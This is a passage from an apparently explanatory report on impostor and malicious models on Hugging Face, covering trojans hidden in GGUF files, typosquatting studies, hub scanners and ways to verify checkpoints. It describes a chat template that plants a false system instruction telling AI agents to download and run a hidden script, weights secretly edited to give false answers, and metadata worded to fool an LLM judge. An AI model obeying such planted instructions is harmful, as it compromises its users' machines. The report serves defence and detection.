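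The attacker changed the templates twice on 26 November. The first version of the PowerShell line looked for the model in a fixed location in the Downloads folder, while the second searched all of the user's folders. The attacker was evidently still improving the method when Düzgün found it.

The trojan, called ollie, steals passwords saved in the Chrome, Edge and Brave browsers, though it cannot read those protected by Chrome's newer encryption. It also targets two kinds of cryptocurrency wallet, records keystrokes, and captures the screen and webcam. When the computer is idle, it mines the cryptocurrency Monero. It marks itself as essential to Windows, so trying to stop it crashes the computer.

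According to ThreatRoundup, the `Mir2k` model named after `huihui-ai`, the known uploader of uncensored models, had 1,488 downloads, and the other `Mir2k` model had 458. The borrowed name may have attracted downloads, but the comparison is weak because the two were copies of different models and the attacker uploaded the files on different days. `Mir2k` had also created 12 empty repositories named after expected models, such as `Qwen4-27B`. It could have added files to these repositories once the real models came out.

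The three `timdedid` repositories offered identical copies of a small Qwen3 model for people who work in computer security. Their template targeted AI agents, which can run commands. Whenever the user's latest message contained "What is", the template inserted a false system instruction to download a script and run it in a hidden window.

This could work only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so what it did is unknown. The phrase "what is" is so common that it would have triggered the trap often, making the trap likely both to catch a victim and to be noticed.

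Düzgün does not present either method as wholly new. Pillar Security had shown in July 2025 that a GGUF chat template could carry hidden instructions, and Fogel and colleagues had tested such templates on 18 models in 2026. Both were laboratory studies, and Düzgün found no earlier public report of an attacker combining a hidden program with a template that changed days later.

The title of Düzgün's report refers to more than 2,400 victims, but Cornelißen notes that the number of infected computers is unknown. The download count kept rising after the scan and had reached 2,807 by 28 November, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026).

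Hugging Face disabled all five repositories, but a copy of the `timdedid` model was still available on Ollama on 29 November, with 173 downloads. Cornelißen confirmed it was the same file by comparing its SHA-256 hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, with the one Düzgün had published.

### How visible each payload is to a scanner

Scanners missed most of these files, though some were easier to recognize than others. The table lists what a scanner could have looked for in each.

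| Payload | What a scanner could look for | Result in the known cases |
|---|---|---|
| Python files | Code that installs programs or sends data away | No threat detected in `qwen2-tiny`; no warning for `mistral-7b-utterance` |
| Pickle file | Instructions stored among the numbers, or a file far too small for a model | "No issue" or unfinished scans for `lqc_model` |
| Chat template | Text that orders a model or agent to give or run commands | No alert from antivirus programs or pickle scanners for the five GGUF models |
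| Program at the end of a GGUF file | Data after the point where the weights should end | No alert for the two `Mir2k` models |
| Altered weights | Numbers that differ from the original's | No scan reported for PoisonGPT |

Data at the end of a GGUF file is the easiest of these to find. The start of the file records where the weights end, so a scanner can detect extra data by comparing that point with the file's total size, without recognizing the hidden program or reading the weights. An ordinary virus scan is less suited to this because Hugging Face scans only files under 2 gigabytes for viruses, according to Cornelißen. A model with nine billion weights takes up about 4.5 gigabytes even when each weight is compressed to four bits.

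Chat templates and Python files are readable text, so someone who read the malicious ones closely would probably have noticed the problem. Writing a scanner rule to detect them is harder, because genuine templates also contain instructions about using tools, and genuine loading code also opens files and downloads data. A strict rule would cause many false alarms.

A file of altered weights has the right format and size and contains no instructions or extra data. Inspecting any single weight does not show that it is wrong.

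A scanner could still have detected PoisonGPT by comparing its file's hash with that of EleutherAI's original, because any change to the weights changes the hash. Comparing the weights themselves could also have shown that only one matrix differed, whereas ordinary further training usually changes weights throughout a model. These checks work only if the scanner can identify the right original and the impostor's model is supposed to be an exact copy.

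An impostor can avoid a comparison with the original weights by calling the model a further-trained or converted version, whose weights are expected to differ. Edited weights are common on Hugging Face. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July the site hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" and "uncensored". A scanner that flagged every changed weight would flag these models along with any altered in secret.

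The remaining option is to question the model, but this reveals an edit only if the tester asks about the right subject. If an edit affects one in a million of the questions a tester might choose, a test with 10,000 randomly chosen questions has only about a 1% chance of finding it.

This is why the lack of known criminal cases is weak evidence that there are none. If each altered model has a probability *d* of being discovered, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* of them go unnoticed is

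(1 − *d*)ⁿ.

If there are ten such models, the chance of missing them all is about 0.1% when each has a 50% chance of being discovered, and about 90% when each has a 1% chance. Nobody has measured the chance of discovery, *d*, for altered weights, but it is probably much lower than for malicious code. Researchers found several of the code cases through clues such as leftover backup files, leaked keys or a tiny weights file, and a careful edit to the weights would leave none of these. PoisonGPT became known because its makers announced it.

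The incentives also suggest that criminals seldom alter weights. A miner or password stealer starts making money within minutes, and the attacker can see that it is working. A false answer about the moon earns nothing, and the attacker may never learn whether anyone read it. The incentives would be different for an attacker who wanted to spread propaganda or make a programming model write insecure code, both of which Huynh and Hardouin warned about in 2023. Insecure code could be worth a lot of money to an attacker who knew which company was using the model.

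## How common impostors are and how many people they reach

Researchers found many of the known impostors through lucky clues, so those cases cannot show how common impostors are. Ningyuan Li of Beijing University of Technology and four colleagues tried to measure this by searching Hugging Face for lookalike names. They presented their paper, *Exploring Typo Squatting Threats in the Hugging Face Ecosystem*, at the Internetware conference in June 2025 and described it as the first large-scale study of its kind.

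| | Number searched | Compared with | Lookalikes found | Rate | Share judged to be bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 1,020,755 | The 100 most downloaded | 1,574 | 1 in 650 | 10.4% "suspicious and harmful" |
| Datasets | 219,812 | The 100 most trending | 625 | 1 in 350 | 42.2% of a sample apparently intentional |
| Organizations | 127,011 | No list named in the abstract | 302 | 1 in 420 | 4.8% explicitly malicious |

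The standard in the last column differs by row. Someone can deliberately imitate a dataset's name without meaning harm, so the 42.2% figure does not show that datasets are more dangerous than models.

### Turning the percentages into counts

If the sample was representative, about 264 of the 625 datasets were deliberate imitations. The reliability of this estimate depends on the sample size, which is not in the abstract. With a random sample of 100, the true number could easily be from 210 to 320.

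The 4.8% figure for organizations probably also comes from a sample or some other subset, because no whole number of the 302 organizations gives that percentage. Fourteen would be 4.6% and fifteen would be 5.0%. An estimate of 14 or 15 malicious organizations is therefore rough.

The figure for models could cover all 1,574, since 163 and 164 are each 10.4% of that total when rounded. If it does, about one model in 6,200 was a suspicious lookalike. It is less clear how many of these could have harmed anyone, because the abstract does not define "suspicious and harmful characteristics". The phrase might cover anything from a password stealer to a misleading model card. Li and colleagues reported the suspicious cases to Hugging Face.

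### What a search by name overcounts

Most of the 1,574 models were probably not impostors. Comparing about a million names with 100 others makes 102 million pairs, so a rule that wrongly matched only one pair in 100,000 would produce about 1,000 false matches.

Honest derivatives that keep the original model's name are the most obvious source of such errors. Li and colleagues must have excluded many of them somehow, because a rule that flagged every model related to a popular one would have found far more than 1,574. Jiang, Synovic and colleagues had already counted 10,247 models that depended on the BERT architecture alone.

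Parked names also inflate the count. People register a name for a project they never start, or to keep others from taking it. The repository may be empty and harmless when a researcher checks it, but the owner can add files later.

### What it misses

A comparison with the 100 most downloaded models cannot find impostors of less popular ones. On PyPI, the Python package registry, attackers often imitated less popular packages. IQT, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, examined 40 known attacks in *Bewear! Python Typosquatting Is About More Than Typos* and found that 11 imitated one of the 50 most downloaded packages. A search limited to those 50 would have missed the other 29. IQT still concluded that attackers concentrated on popular packages, which is correct because those 11 attacks were aimed at a tiny part of the registry.

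Download rankings are slow to include new models such as OpenAI's Privacy Filter, and they cannot include unreleased ones such as DeepSeek-R2. Searches for similar spellings miss names like `facebook-llama`, as well as the abandoned accounts that Unit 42 studied.

A more serious problem is that a search finds only what is online that day. The number of fakes online is roughly the number that appear each day times the number of days each one lasts. If ten malicious fakes appeared every day and the hub removed each after two days, a search would find about 20, although 3,650 had appeared in a year. A harmless parked name can stay up for years, and any search during that time would find it. A single search therefore understates the proportion of uploaded lookalikes that are malicious.

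Düzgün's November 2026 scan has the same limitation. It found five malicious models among 3.27 million, or one in 655,000, which is about a hundredth of Li's rate for suspicious lookalikes. The two results do not conflict, because Düzgün looked for malicious chat templates and data hidden in GGUF files, whatever the model was called. The scan would not have counted an impostor that used a pickle file or a Python script.

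Hugging Face now has more than three times as many models as Li and colleagues searched. At the same rate, it would have about 5,000 lookalikes of its 100 most popular models, but nobody seems to have repeated the search.

### From downloads to victims

Even a complete list of impostors would not show how many people they harmed. To work out the number of victims from download counts, an investigator needs to know how many different people downloaded the files, how many of them ran the malicious part, and how many of their computers it worked on.

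None of these numbers is public for the fake Privacy Filter, which had about 244,000 downloads. If 1% of the downloads came from separate real people and a fifth of those people ran the script on Windows, there were about 490 victims. If only 0.01% of the downloads came from separate real people and the same fraction ran the script, there were about five. Both assumptions fit HiddenLayer's view that the download count was inflated.

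Hugging Face counted 2,428 downloads of the five GGUF models. Because it counts downloads and not people, Düzgün reasoned that at most 2,428 people were affected. This is probably right but not guaranteed, because one person can download a file and share it with a whole office, and somebody had also copied one of the models to Ollama, whose downloads Hugging Face does not count.

Payments to attackers are better evidence because they show that the malicious program ran. Antipov reports Pluto's estimate that the fake Qwen2 models had earned the attackers about $5,000. But a few powerful servers can mine as much cryptocurrency as many ordinary computers, so we can't tell from the sum how many machines were infected.

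Investigators can sometimes see infected machines contact an attacker's server or mining account, as Pluto did with nine machines in one cluster. This is direct evidence of infection, but it covers only machines that were active while someone was watching. Counting machines by internet address is also inexact, because an office may share one address and a laptop may use several in a day.

Stolen data can be a better guide to the number of victims than download counts. ThreatRoundup reports that JFrog found no data from real victims of the ARTEX agent's fake models, so the number of victims was probably zero or close to it.

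Hugging Face's access logs are the best evidence about downloads. The company could filter out automatic checks and repeated requests, count the accounts and IP addresses that fetched the malicious file, and warn the users who were logged in. The logs would not show who ran the file, but they would give a much better upper limit on how many people did than the public download count does.

### Tschacher's experiment with mistyped names

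A researcher can directly count the people who run a fake package by publishing a harmless one that reports back. Nikolai Tschacher, a student at the University of Hamburg, did this in 2015 and 2016 for a bachelor's thesis on software registries.

Tschacher uploaded about 200 packages to PyPI, npm and the Ruby registry RubyGems under names like `reqeusts`, a misspelling of the popular Python package `requests`. According to Help Net Security's *How programmers can be tricked into running bad code*, a program generated 166 of the names by making small changes to real ones. During installation, each package ran a small program that sent basic facts about the computer to Tschacher's server and warned the user that they had probably installed the wrong package.

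*Typosquatting Package Managers* (2016) quotes totals of 45,334 requests to the server from 17,289 different internet addresses over two phases. Edge (2016), in *Typosquatting in package repositories*, says that the phases lasted about two months altogether and that 43% of the people installing the packages used administrator rights, which would have given a malicious program control of the whole computer. A few of the addresses belonged to US government and military networks.

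PyPI accounted for 15,221 addresses, RubyGems for 1,631 and npm for 525. These add up to 88 more than the total of 17,289, presumably because some addresses installed packages from more than one registry. Edge thought the differences between registries might reflect their popularity or their users' habits.

The program also searched the user's command history for other package names that did not exist, and Tschacher registered some of them for the second phase. Many were wrong names rather than typing errors, such as `git`, a well-known tool that is not a Python package, and `scikit`, a shortening of `scikit-learn`. Edge reports that these names worked well, but that PyPI's operators asked Tschacher to stop reading people's command histories.

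### A single typo over seven months

Tschacher's packages reached an average of about 86 addresses each, but a misspelling of a very popular package's name can reach far more. chris.partridge.tech's *typosquatting nltk on pypi* describes a harmless package called `ntlk`, which its author registered after mistyping `nltk`, a popular language-processing package, three times in a row. In about seven months, people installed it 28,839 times from 10,938 addresses.

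About 76% of the installations came from home and other ordinary internet connections, which suggests that real people made most of them by mistake. Another 18% came from cloud services, though some of these may have been security systems testing new packages.

In both experiments, each address made about 2.6 requests on average. Even a count of installations can therefore be well above the number of people, perhaps because people tend to retry failed installations.

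The author recorded installations because download counts would have been misleading. Security scanners inflate the counts by downloading packages without running them, while copies of the registry lower the counts by supplying packages in downloads that PyPI doesn't record. IQT, however, relies on download counts. It reports that a researcher at the software company HashiCorp registered thousands of lookalike names on PyPI to keep them from attackers, and that these harmless packages had more than 540,000 downloads in about two years. IQT describes each download as a chance to do harm, but scanners alone could account for many of them, since thousands of packages were online for that long.

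The `ntlk` figures also show how rarely a typing error affects a download. At the time, the real package had about two million downloads a week, and the fake had about 945 installations, or one for every 2,100 downloads of the real package. Yet on the programming forum Stack Overflow, the misspelling appeared about once for every 87 correct spellings. The author attributes the difference to the fact that most downloads are automatic, made by programs that read the correct name from a file.

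### How far the experiments apply to model hubs

These experiments are good evidence that people run software under the wrong name, but their numbers do not apply to Hugging Face, where fewer people type a name by hand. A fake package can also do damage more easily than a fake model can. Tschacher's program ran as soon as someone installed it, whereas downloading a model does not normally run anything.

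PoisonGPT is the closest thing to Tschacher's experiment on a model hub, but its 40 or so downloads don't provide a usable estimate of how many people would overlook the missing "h".

The names Tschacher took from command histories are a better guide to model hubs. Those users typed what they intended but were wrong about which packages existed or what they were called. A person who searches for `DeepSeek-R2` before its release makes the same mistake. Jiang, Synovic and colleagues argued in 2023 that squatting could be a greater risk for models than for ordinary packages, because every leading new model creates demand for related ones. They did not measure the risk, but the fakes of 2026 fit their argument.

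### Tracing models into other people's software

Another way to measure reach is to look for a model's address in published code. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, did this for 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's scanner had flagged as unsafe by January 2026. They searched GitHub for each exact address, then looked for the models in Spaces, in software packages and among the base models that other models declare.

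| Where they looked | Flagged models found there | What used or mentioned them |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 5,040 repositories |
| Hugging Face Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 Spaces |
| Models trained further from them | 136 (0.8%) | 419 models |
| Software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |

The scanner flags files that can run code or behave dangerously, whoever published them, so being flagged does not make a model an impostor. The most frequently mentioned flagged model belongs to Hugging Face itself, which uses it for automated tests.

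The most mentioned model, excluding those made for testing, was `lxyuan/distilbert-student`, which classifies text as positive or negative. It had more than 655,000 downloads, and its address appeared in 449 public GitHub repositories.

A mention in code does not prove that anyone runs the model. After Nguyen and colleagues excluded tests and non-Python files, 817 repositories remained. Looking more closely at five software libraries, they found 554 places where the code loaded a flagged model in a way that could trigger the reported danger. In 553 of them, the developer had no safeguard available, had not asked for one or had switched it off. Some of these projects are safer than that suggests, because recent versions of PyTorch block most code in pickle files unless the developer allows it.

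Nguyen and colleagues consider their totals a likely lower bound, because projects can also name a model in a settings file or download it by other means. They found no code that checked where a model came from or compared its hash with a known one. If one of these projects started loading a model from an impostor, it would therefore probably keep doing so until the hub removed the repository.

Researchers could run the same search for the addresses of known impostors. They would have to discard lists of malicious models and articles about them, which also contain those addresses. The search would miss most people who downloaded `Mir2k`'s models to chat with on a home computer, since they had no reason to publish code.

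## How hubs find and remove impostors

A hub can stop an impostor when they register a name, when they upload files, or after someone reports the repository. Hugging Face appears to rely mostly on scanning files and responding to reports.

### Names at registration

Hugging Face refuses a name that another account already holds, but its terms of service don't describe any check for names that resemble a known one. It doesn't seem to reserve the names of famous organizations either, since strangers had registered Visa's and SpaceX's by 2024.

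Some software registries do more. Jiang, Çakar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Active and Stealthy Typosquatting Threats in Package Registries*, report that npm measures the edit distance between package names and blocks those that are deceptively close to a popular one. PyPI forbids deceptively similar names for users, organizations and projects. npm also forbids registering a name just to keep it for later, but according to its *Dispute Resolution* page, it does not proactively scan for this.

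GitHub gives account names to whoever asks first, and it releases the name of an account that looks unused only for trademark complaints. It also bans deceptively similar usernames and organization names, along with copied profile pictures. GitHub says that a similar name isn't necessarily impersonation and that it considers the context, so a person has to judge each case.

Hugging Face was more flexible with Debian, which got its name back after gathering members in a temporary organization. Kastner reported that another user with a debian.org address then joined the reclaimed organization automatically. This procedure helps an organization that notices the squatter and asks for its name, but not the people who trusted the account before then.

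### Rules and complaints

Hugging Face's terms forbid misleading content, and its content policy forbids material that infringes someone else's intellectual property. The policy is dated 10 April 2025, according to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a record kept by ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms. Hugging Face can remove content or suspend an account that breaks the policy. According to ConductAtlas, it can also "unrank" content, which presumably means keeping it out of lists such as trending.

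Hugging Face has treated impersonation as a violation, though not consistently. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that a co-founder removed a model of Xi's voice partly because impersonation without consent broke the company's terms. Similar models of Joe Biden stayed online. That dispute was about a person's voice, but Hugging Face has enforced other rules inconsistently too. In October 2026, it took down a model marketed for cyberattacks and left similar ones up. Stokel-Walker asked why but got no answer.

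A laboratory whose model page someone has copied can send Hugging Face a takedown notice at dmca@huggingface.co, an address named after the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US copyright law. Copyright is difficult to use against an impostor of an open model. OpenAI had released Privacy Filter under a licence that lets anyone copy and redistribute it, so its best complaint about `Open-OSS` would have concerned the use of its name, which the licence doesn't authorise.

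An uploader can contest a takedown notice. If the reply meets the legal requirements, the company that complained has 14 US business days to take legal action. Hugging Face doesn't need to wait for this process when a repository contains malware, because its terms let it remove anything at its discretion.

Hugging Face's public list, *Takedown notices*, includes notices from Meta, Stability AI, the New York Times and the Pokémon Company, but it doesn't show whether any of these notices concerned a false name.

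### How TypoSmart searches for lookalikes

A hub could also look for impostors before anyone complains. TypoSmart, a detection tool later renamed ConfuGuard, searches for suspicious names in three stages.

TypoSmart first turns every name into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that similar names have similar lists. It uses FastText, which builds each embedding from fragments of words, so `colorama` and `colourama` get similar embeddings. Jiang and colleagues trained FastText further on real package names to cover terms that are common in software but rare in ordinary English. For a Hugging Face address, TypoSmart embeds the owner and model names separately, so it can detect when only the owner's name is an imitation.

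The second stage looks for popular names close to the one being checked. An index of the embeddings lets the program find the most likely matches without comparing every pair. TypoSmart treated 13,252 Hugging Face models as popular and compared less popular models with all of them. It compared each popular model only with others that had at least ten times its downloads.

Attackers could exploit this rule by inflating download counts. With 244,000 downloads, the fake Privacy Filter might have counted as popular. TypoSmart would then have compared it only with models that had at least 2.4 million downloads, and the real Privacy Filter, which was about two weeks old, may not have had that many.

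In the third stage, TypoSmart applies ten rules to the metadata of each suspicious match, looking for signs that it is legitimate. For example, it clears a package that shares a maintainer with the original, has a clearly different purpose, or comes from an organization on an approved list. TypoSmart uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to help with these checks, including judging whether a maintainer is well known.

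### What TypoSmart found

The metadata rules greatly reduced false alarms. Jiang and colleagues randomly sampled 665 packages that an earlier tool had flagged but that contained no malware. TypoSmart correctly cleared 425 of the 642 still available. The researchers report that the false-positive rate fell from 75.4% to 5%, although clearing 425 packages would lower it by about 66 percentage points, not 70.

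This test probably overstates how well the tool works, because the researchers had studied the same 665 packages when they wrote the rules. The packages also came from npm, PyPI and RubyGems, so the 5% figure is weak evidence about models.

Results from actual use are more convincing. The security company Socket, where Jiang had interned, ran TypoSmart for a month in December 2024, and the registries removed 3,658 packages it had flagged. Of these, 3,075 (84%) contained malware. Another 15 contained nothing overtly harmful but were clearly posing as other packages.

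These packages came from npm, PyPI and possibly the registry for the Go programming language, which the paper mentions in one place but not another. None came from Hugging Face. Jiang and colleagues also ran the tool on a random sample of at least 5,000 packages from each of six registries. It flagged 239 in RubyGems, 67 in npm and 29 in PyPI, but none on Hugging Face.

That zero could occur even if the hub had impostors. Li and colleagues' 2025 search suggests that about one model in 6,200 was a suspicious lookalike, so a sample of 5,000 would contain fewer than one on average. Jiang and colleagues say TypoSmart can recognize the `facebook-llama` impostor that Protect AI had reported, but recognizing a known case is much easier than finding a new one among a million models.

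Speed is not a serious obstacle to screening new models. TypoSmart took about 16 seconds to check a Hugging Face model fully, and nearly all of that time went to the metadata stage. The number of public models grew by roughly 2,000 a day between June and November 2026. One computer could check that many in about nine hours, or less if most names never reached the metadata stage.

People are a scarcer resource. Over about two months, Socket confirmed 2,153 threats while another 56,025 waited for review.

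### Why honest derivatives make models harder

Legitimate derivatives usually keep the original model's name, so a search for similar names would flag many of them as well as impostors. Telling the two apart would therefore depend mostly on the metadata rules, and an impostor can satisfy several of those.

One TypoSmart rule clears harmless copies, which the tool identifies by comparing their descriptions, version histories and files with the original's. The fake Privacy Filter had an almost identical model card, so the tool would have needed to detect the changed instructions or the malicious scripts to distinguish it from a harmless copy. Another rule treats a missing licence or homepage as suspicious, but an impostor who copies a complete card copies these details too.

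A third rule clears packages with more than five versions or an update in the past 30 days. Taken literally, it would clear every impostor less than a month old. The tool still caught thousands of packages, so Socket must have applied the rule more strictly or combined it with other evidence.

Using a language model as a judge creates another vulnerability. The uploader writes the metadata that GPT-4o reads, and Jiang and colleagues warn that an attacker could word it so that the model approves the package.

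False positives harm honest publishers. Socket's system flagged a legitimate package because its name resembled another's and it had no README file. Socket then added its customers to the approved list. A hub that did the same for its paying organizations would protect them from false accusations but leave volunteers at risk.

### What file scanners can tell

Hugging Face scans uploaded files for viruses and checks pickle files for dangerous instructions. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, notes in its guide to Hugging Face that users can see the results before downloading a model.

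*Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that when a scan finds a possible problem, Hugging Face usually flags the model but leaves it online. Deleting every flagged model would remove many legitimate ones.

A scanner examines the contents of a model's files, so a clean result does not show who published the model. The same safe file would pass whether it came from `openai` or `Open-OSS`, and a copy with secretly altered weights could pass too. A warning is equally poor evidence of impersonation, because a famous laboratory may still publish its models in the pickle format, which can trigger a warning.

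*Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes MalHug, an early attempt to scan a whole hub for malicious code. MalHug unpacked model files and collected the scripts that load datasets. It then traced how data moved through the code, for example from a file of passwords to a network connection, and looked for patterns typical of attacks.

MalHug ran for more than three months on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. It checked over 705,000 models and 176,000 datasets and found 91 malicious models, about one in 7,700, and nine malicious dataset scripts. Some opened reverse shells or stole passwords from browsers, as the impostors of 2026 did.

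Tracing how data moves through a program works better than looking for known malware, because an attacker can rewrite the code without changing what it does. Hugging Face's scanners still missed the Python code in `qwen2-tiny` two years later.

One scan at upload isn't enough either, because attackers can add malicious content later. `Mir2k` added its malicious chat templates days after uploading the models. Jiang and colleagues found that about 14% of known malicious packages in older registries were also harmless for some time before the attacker added malware. They estimated the delay from the date of the last version because the registries had already deleted the packages.

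Hugging Face should be able to scan the whole hub regularly, since Düzgün, an outside researcher, has already done it once. A free tool, `gguf-radar`, can detect the same malicious templates and hidden data. According to Faisal, the hub's 226,310 GGUF repositories held 2.56 petabytes of weights, but a scanner doesn't have to read the weights to find data added after them.

Attackers can also imitate the hub's safety tools. Hugging Face has a bot that proposes safetensors versions of models stored in riskier formats. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes researchers who built a malicious PyTorch model that let them pose as this bot. They could have proposed changes to other people's models under the name of a bot that the owners had good reason to trust.

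### Reporting and removal

Anyone can report a suspicious repository from its page. Hugging Face's *Moderation* lists the possible reasons as an ethical issue, a legal issue, a model that doesn't work, or something else, with no separate choice for impersonation or malware. The report opens a public discussion, which may warn other visitors but also alerts the impostor. Security researchers can write to the company's security team instead.

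The table shows how long some malicious repositories lasted and what happened afterwards.

| Case | Time on Hugging Face | What returned or remained |
|---|---|---|
| `lqc_model`, March 2026 | Three days before discovery | No return reported |
| Fake Qwen2 miners, autumn 2026 | Not reported for the first accounts | 19 more repositories within days |
| ARTEX agent's models, 24 November 2026 | Less than a day | A second fake five hours after the first |
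| `Mir2k` models, November 2026 | Up to six days | The hidden program on users' computers |
| `timdedid` models, November 2026 | Not reported | A copy on Ollama |

The fake Qwen2 models are the clearest case of removal failing to stop an attacker. After complaints, Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope deleted the accounts linked to the first wave, but the attacker returned within days. When Antipov's article appeared on 31 October, Hugging Face had blocked the most popular model, `MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny`, but a copy from another account, `htt0118`, was still available.

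Removal was still worthwhile because each new account starts without the old one's downloads and likes, and links to the old repository stop working. But opening an account takes almost no effort, so an attacker can treat removal as a minor setback.

Hubs could make it harder for impostors to return by keeping the hash of every malicious file they remove and blocking identical uploads. An attacker can evade this by changing one byte, but not all do. The `timdedid` file on Ollama was an exact copy, so Ollama could have detected it automatically if the two hubs had shared a list of hashes.

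A hub also has to stop anyone from reusing a removed impostor's name. If it deleted the account completely, a second attacker could take over the name, as Unit 42 found with other deleted accounts, and reach any program that still loaded the first attacker's model.

### How open registration should be

Hugging Face does not appear to have announced any new check on names, or changes to its badge or trending list, since the fake Privacy Filter of May 2026. In June, the company introduced a new search box in its *Changelog* and promised to match results better in the following weeks. These changes could help users find official models, but the company didn't present them as a defence against impostors.

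Hugging Face announced several security improvements after AI agents broke into its systems in July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists replaced access keys, tighter controls on its computing clusters and faster alerts for staff. These measures protect the company's own systems and don't affect who can register a name.

The argument for stricter registration is that open accounts make attacks easy to repeat. In the game-cheat campaign, also covered in *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (Fadilpašić, 2026), attackers posted thousands of fake pages. If a hub checked the identity of everyone who opened an organization, or delayed new accounts' first uploads, attackers would find it harder to recover from each removal. The hub could also stop someone from registering a company's exact name and inviting its employees.

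Name checks would have done little against the main campaigns of autumn 2026. `MENXIANGYU`, `Mir2k` and `timdedid` don't resemble any laboratory's name, and an attacker with a stolen account doesn't need to register a name. Stricter rules for organizations might lead more impostors to pose as hobbyists.

Blocking every lookalike would also hurt far more honest users than criminals. Li and colleagues' data include about 20 other organizations with lookalike names for each explicitly malicious one. Some of those 20 may be squatters waiting to act, but many are probably small groups that chose a similar name by chance. Identity checks are also a burden, especially for students and for volunteers who prefer to publish under a pseudonym.

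Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source* that Hugging Face's public policy director fears repeated attacks could force open-source AI platforms to restrict access. The company's business depends on open access, and so does some of the best security work. Düzgün, for example, could search three million repositories for malware because they were public.

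A hub can limit its checks to suspicious accounts. Jiang and colleagues suggest a "grey list" of suspicious packages that stay online while the registry watches them for changes. Hugging Face, which can already unrank content, could let a new account with a lookalike name publish but keep its models off the trending list until a person had reviewed them. An honest group would lose a few days of publicity. If the check had caught the fake Privacy Filter's name, the model would not have stayed at the top of the trending list.

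## How to check that a checkpoint is the official one

Some impostors will get past any check a hub makes, so users also need to check models themselves. The table lists seven ways to do this, roughly from weakest to strongest, with cases that each would have stopped or missed.

| Check | Would have stopped | Would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the namespace | `EleuterAI`, if the reader noticed the missing "h" | `Open-OSS`, unless the reader knew OpenAI's real namespace |
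| Following the laboratory's own link | `EleuterAI`, `Open-OSS`, `facebook-llama`, `dtonala/DeepSeek-R2` | `Mir2k` and `timdedid`, which posed as hobbyists |
| Refusing loading code | `qwen2-tiny`, `mistral-7b-utterance` | `lqc_model`, which had its code in a pickle file |
| Accepting only safetensors | `lqc_model`, `alshaya/mobilenet` | Altered weights like PoisonGPT's |
| Fixing a commit hash | The later change to `Mir2k`'s chat templates | Anything malicious in the version the user chose |
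| Comparing files with the laboratory's hashes | PoisonGPT's altered weights | Conversions such as `Mir2k`'s |
| Verifying the laboratory's signature | PoisonGPT and the fake Privacy Filter, if the laboratories had signed the originals | Conversions such as `Mir2k`'s |

The order is approximate. Refusing to run a repository's loading code and accepting only safetensors files limit the damage a file can do, but they don't show where it came from.

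### Starting from the laboratory's website

Checking the namespace is quick, but it helps only a user who already knows the correct one. A user who doesn't can follow a link from the laboratory's own website. Someone who started from OpenAI's site would have reached `openai/privacy-filter`, and someone who looked on DeepSeek's site for its unreleased R2 model would have found no link. The user has to find the website independently of the model card, because an impostor chooses the links on a fake one.

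Old links are less reliable because they may point to abandoned Hugging Face names, which anyone can register. Unit 42 found such names in thousands of GitHub repositories, as well as in model cards, documentation and example notebooks. A link on a page that the laboratory still maintains is therefore much better evidence than a line of code in an old tutorial.

### Limiting what the files can do

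Leaving `trust_remote_code` off blocks legitimate models that need custom code as well as malicious ones, so some users will have to make exceptions. All users should keep Transformers up to date because of the flaw that let code run even with the setting off.

Accepting only safetensors would have kept out `lqc_model`'s pickle file and `Mir2k`'s hidden trojan, but it doesn't keep out malicious chat templates. It is also impractical for people who run models in llama.cpp, because they usually need GGUF.

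### Fixing the version

A user who requested `Mir2k`'s 24 November version by its commit hash would have kept the harmless chat template when the attacker replaced it two days later, but would still have had the trojan.

Unit 42 recommends requesting models by a fixed commit hash to defend against people who take over abandoned names. The new owner can upload a different model to the old address, but it will have a different commit hash, so a request for the original version should fail instead of delivering the attacker's files.

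A fixed commit hash can't correct a wrong first choice, such as `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`.

### Comparing file hashes

SHA-256, the most common cryptographic hash, produces a 256-bit value, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same value, and nobody has publicly shown a practical way to make a different file that gives the same value.

A toy checkpoint with a single weight, saved as the text character "1", has a SHA-256 value that begins `6b86b273ff34fce1`. If someone changes the weight to "2", the value begins `d4735e3a265e16ee`, which has no visible relation to the first. Changing one weight among six billion has the same effect.

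A matching hash shows that a checkpoint is official only if the reference hash is the official one. An impostor's page can show the correct hash of the impostor's own file, so a user who compares the two will find a match.

Hugging Face (2025) added a command, `hf cache verify`, that compares the files on a user's disk with the checksums of a repository that the user names. It does not check whether that repository is the official one. Someone who had downloaded PoisonGPT from `EleuterAI` would have found the altered weights only by checking them against the real `EleutherAI` repository, because the files would have matched the checksums in `EleuterAI`.

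The command also warns about extra files, so comparing the fake Privacy Filter with OpenAI's repository should have flagged `start.bat` and `loader.py`. The command can also reveal changes to the copy on the user's disk. Siddiq and colleagues describe changing that copy as another way to attack someone who downloaded the right model.

A reference hash from the official repository is good evidence unless an attacker controls the official account. Someone with a stolen access token could replace the file, and the hub would then display the new file's hash. This is a realistic danger, since researchers cited in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern et al., 2025) found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face tokens. A hash published on the laboratory's own website would be safer, because the attacker would have to break into the website too.

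A laboratory that publishes a list of hashes has to keep it current. *BadNets* (2017), an early study of tampered neural networks, reports that neither the published hash of a model called Network in Network nor an earlier one matched the file available for download. The researchers guessed that the author had updated the model and forgotten to update the hash. A mismatch is a good reason not to use a file, but it doesn't prove tampering.

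### How model signing works

In September 2024, a participant at an industry meeting said it was an open problem to verify that a downloaded model came from its claimed publisher (*S3C2 Summit 2024-09*, 2025). Model signing is the main attempt to solve this problem.

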